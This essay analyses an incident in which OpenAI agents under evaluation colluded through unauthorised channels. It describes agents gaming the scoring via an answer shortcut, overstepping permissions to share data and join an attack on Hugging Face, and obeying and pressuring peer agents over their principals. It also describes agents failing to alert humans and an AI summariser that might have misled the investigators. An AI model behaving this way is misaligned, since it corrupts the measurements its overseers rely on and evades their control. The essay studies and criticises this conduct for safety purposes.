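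Most of what we know about these agents' reasons comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

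### Who took the risks

Each agent had its own task and a limited budget for reasoning. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers. But they believed the scoring would also check how they got the answers, and that an agent that saw its answer too early would fail whatever it did next. They called such an agent "poisoned".

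Wijk and colleagues use the term "self-risking experiments" for tests in which an agent risked its own task to get information for the group. Some of these tests could destroy something the agent needed to finish. Others would give results only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so it would never see them.

Agent 49903 proposed a test of the second kind on 9 July. Several agents that had nearly used up their budgets soon tried it, although a mistake could make them fail. One reasoned that it would not be there to see the result but that running the test would be altruistic.

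Other agents recruited many of the later volunteers. An agent directing much of the group's work told some long-running agents to look for others with little budget left and persuade them to take part. The recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily.

One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, reasoning that it should "obey collective". It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned and had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. It decided to run the experiment, but it is unclear whether it did.

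Another agent, EARLY, still had a very large budget and worried that stopping would forfeit its chance of passing. Other agents urged it to make the sacrifice immediately. EARLY eventually agreed because it thought its chances were "maybe already near zero". Wijk and colleagues could not find out what happened next. In a third case, an agent got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

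Some agents seem to have lost their runs. One announced a test that might crash it and never reported back. Its transcript ends just after the test. The other agents warned against repeating the test and became more careful. During a different set of risky tests, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period of the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the tests were the cause.

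The recruiters' behaviour is much weaker evidence of concern for others. The agent directing them believed it was poisoned and hoped to use the results itself, so a purely selfish agent in its position would also have wanted others to take the risks.

### A 2% chance and a 60% chance

How much an agent gives up by failing on purpose depends on how likely it was to pass. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, and an experiment is certain to make the agent that runs it fail. The result would raise the chance of passing by half a percentage point for each of 100 other agents, so the total benefit, b, is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

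| Agent's chance of passing | What it gives up (c) | What the others gain (b) | Weight on others (λ) needed to volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.5 | above 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.5 | above 1.2 |

The agent with a 2% chance should volunteer even if it cares about another agent's score only a twentieth as much as its own, while the agent with a 60% chance should refuse even if it cares about every other agent's score as much as its own. It therefore makes sense for a group to look for volunteers with poor prospects. But an agent that believes it has already failed needs almost no concern for others to agree, so we can infer little about how much it cares from its agreement.

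The message to KAM1196A addressed both c and b. If an agent has no score left to lose, c is zero, and if the result will save hundreds of others, b is very large. Even the agent with a 60% chance of passing would need a λ of only 0.006 if it believed that its experiment would turn 100 certain failures into passes. A recruiter that exaggerates the benefit can therefore get large sacrifices from agents that care very little about others.

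In this case, the agents were wrong about both numbers. OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had found its answer, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. An agent that thought it was giving up a 2% chance of passing may have been giving up a near-certain pass. The others gained nothing, because they were trying to get around a check that did not exist. OpenAI says that none of this work improved the agents' scores.

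OpenAI was using these scores to measure what its models could do, so they had a real use, unlike the points in a Dictator Game. But this was an evaluation and not training, so an agent's failure did not make the model less likely to volunteer again.

### The agent that changed its mind

Agent 49903, which had proposed the first test, later prepared a more ambitious one but removed it minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the test might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its task and would be useful only if the shortcut's answer was wrong, which it considered less than 5% likely. Wijk and colleagues interpret this as the agent deciding that the benefit of the discovery did not outweigh the risk to its own task.

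This decision is hard to explain if 49903 cared much about the whole group. A 5% chance of enabling 100 others to pass is an expected gain of 5 points, while a 20% risk of losing its own pass is an expected loss of at most 0.2, so an agent with λ above 0.04 would have gone ahead. But the test might also have helped 49903 pass, and its 5% estimate may have referred only to its own score. If so, it may not have been weighing the others' interests at all when it withdrew.

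### No sign of free-riding

An agent could have free-ridden by spending its whole budget on its own task and using what the others discovered. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents doing this, or trying to get others to do the generally useful work for them. Agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks, and a small fraction stayed focused on those tasks.

Much of the help required little sacrifice, which makes this less surprising. An agent that shares a discovery still has it, just as the agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment could share their pieces of information without losing them. For example, the agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. The temptation to free-ride was greater in the self-risking experiments, where one agent could lose its run and all the others could use the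 result.

Wijk and colleagues may also have missed some free-riding. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, including one for agents that helped their peers, but none specifically for agents that took help without giving any.

### What an AI-run investigation can establish

There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues could not read them all. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

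The model made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make a volunteer's motives sound better than they were. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. OpenAI also let the researchers publish only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, so others appear only in paraphrase.

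The only figure for how many agents wanted to help others comes from a different part of the incident. The researchers had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour for recruitment. Agents could have more than one motive, and 97 were classified as interested in the scoring and 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

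So we can't say that 21% of the agents, or 21% of the volunteers in the self-risking experiments, were altruistic. The report also doesn't give the share of agents that agreed when a recruiter asked. It shows that some agents knowingly took risks for others, but not how common this was.

### What OpenAI says about its training

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through an official tool. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found rare cases in which agents without this tool had communicated in other ways. It believes that this behaviour "started due to generalization from multi-agent training", meaning that the agents had learned that working with others was useful and applied this where OpenAI had not intended it.

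OpenAI's technical report adds that training then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

This explains why the agents might have looked for one another, but not why some of them then gave up their own chances of passing. OpenAI also didn't say in its summary of the incident how it divided reward among agents in its multi-agent training.

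### The group-reward hypothesis and its rivals

Some people outside OpenAI have guessed that it gave agents a group reward during training. Suppose five agents work on five hard tasks, and each agent's reward is the number of tasks the group passes. If they work separately, each has a 10% chance of passing, so the expected reward is 0.5. If one abandons its own task to explore, and its discoveries raise the other four agents' chances to 30%, the expected reward is 1.2. The explorer gets this reward too, so training makes it more likely to give up its own task again.

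For these agents, λ is 1, as it was for OpenAI Five when team spirit reached its maximum. The July evaluation did not share scores among agents, so the volunteers would have been following a habit that had earned reward only in training. Supporters of the hypothesis compare this to kin selection, but they have no direct evidence that OpenAI trained the model this way.

Another possibility is that the agents were following orders. An agent that works under another agent can learn that following instructions leads to reward, even if it doesn't know how its work fits into the whole. It may never have had a score of its own to give up. Such an agent might later obey a stranger on a message board. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests from peers as instructions. Their report did not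 investigate this because it was out of scope.

OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent forgot its concerns, treated the message as authorisation and continued.

The agents may also have been imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about loyal teams and people who give up their lives for others. KAM1196A's appeal to fairness would fit into such a story. In Rehm's simulated fishing community, a note about duty made agents far more willing to accept their own removal.

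These explanations make different predictions, although real training could combine all three:

| Change | If group reward is the cause | If obedience is the cause | If imitation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own chance of passing rises | It volunteers less | Little effect | Depends on how people in similar stories behave |
| The benefit to others falls to almost nothing | It stops volunteering | It still volunteers if told to | It may volunteer if the request sounds noble |
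| Nobody asks | It volunteers if the benefit is large enough | It doesn't volunteer | It may volunteer if the situation resembles a familiar story |
| Training never shares reward among agents | The behaviour disappears | The behaviour remains if training rewards following peers' instructions | The behaviour remains |

No single explanation fits all the evidence. Obedience alone does not easily explain the first volunteers, who responded to an idea with no recruiter pressing them. It explains KAM1196A much better, since that agent decided to obey the collective, though it also considered the total benefit. Volunteers often had little to lose, as the group-reward hypothesis predicts, but recruiters looked for such agents, so the pattern may reflect whom the recruiters asked rather than how the volunteers decided.

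The words agents use are weak evidence for imitation, because a language model will describe any motive in words it learned from people. Claude agents often fought one another in Anthropic's trials, but this is not very informative either, because those agents had conflicting assignments, whereas a single discovery could have helped all of OpenAI's agents.

A developer could test the hypotheses by training one copy of a model on group rewards and another on individual rewards. It could then give both copies the same chance to sacrifice a score, while varying how much they would lose, how much others would gain and whether anyone asked them to do it. Outsiders can't run this test on the main model from the incident because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it.

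### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is developing training tasks that teach them to stay within their original assignment and permissions when they meet "persuasive peers". Other training rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI has also isolated its agents more strictly and expanded its monitoring of their reasoning.

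Whether these changes would prevent similar sacrifices depends on why the agents gave up their scores. Training an agent to distrust orders from its peers should help if the agent was obeying them. It would do less to stop an agent that values other agents' scores, because such an agent might volunteer without being told to, much as the first volunteers did in July.

Training agents to stop when a task is impossible could help in both cases. An agent that can stop safely doesn't need other agents to help it cheat. If enough agents stopped, volunteers would have fewer agents to help and recruiters would have fewer to approach.

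### Loyalty to agents and loyalty to people

*Glimpses of superintelligence*, a personal essay about the incident, takes a more favourable view of the agents' priorities. It compares them to people who build great teams to pursue an important mission, and suggests that putting collective progress ahead of the immediate task is a sign of intelligence. But a good team member also considers whom the team is working for. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and every pass an agent got by cheating would have made the answer less accurate. Helping another agent get a higher score would therefore have harmed the people who had set the task.

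The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI updated it in October 2026, and the new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model's work within what OpenAI and the developers allow. Another agent does not gain a place in this order just by posting a message.

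This principle is older than the incident. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier rule that models must treat instructions in quoted text, files and tool output as information, not as orders. A message from an unknown agent would normally reach a model in one of these ways, so the model could use a fact in the message, such as a warning that a test had crashed another agent, without obeying its request.

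The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also names manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under this version, models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action to another agent. They should also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

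Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models emphasizes character more and rules less, but its position on other agents is similar. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions from agents it is not working for as information. Claude can be courteous to such agents, but it should not help other AIs, including copies of itself, act unsafely.

These documents allow agents to help one another. A person who asks several agents to work as a team would often want an agent with a 2% chance of finishing to use its remaining budget on a teammate's work. The agent then gives up its own result for something the person wants more. In July, nobody with authority over the agents had asked them to give up their own results.

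Some agents refused to take part. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But their refusals didn't alert anyone at OpenAI. When Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts, they found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

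The new Model Spec tells models to flag evidence of misaligned behaviour and to support human oversight. An agent can do this only if it has a way to reach a person, so developers need to provide one, even for agents meant to work alone.
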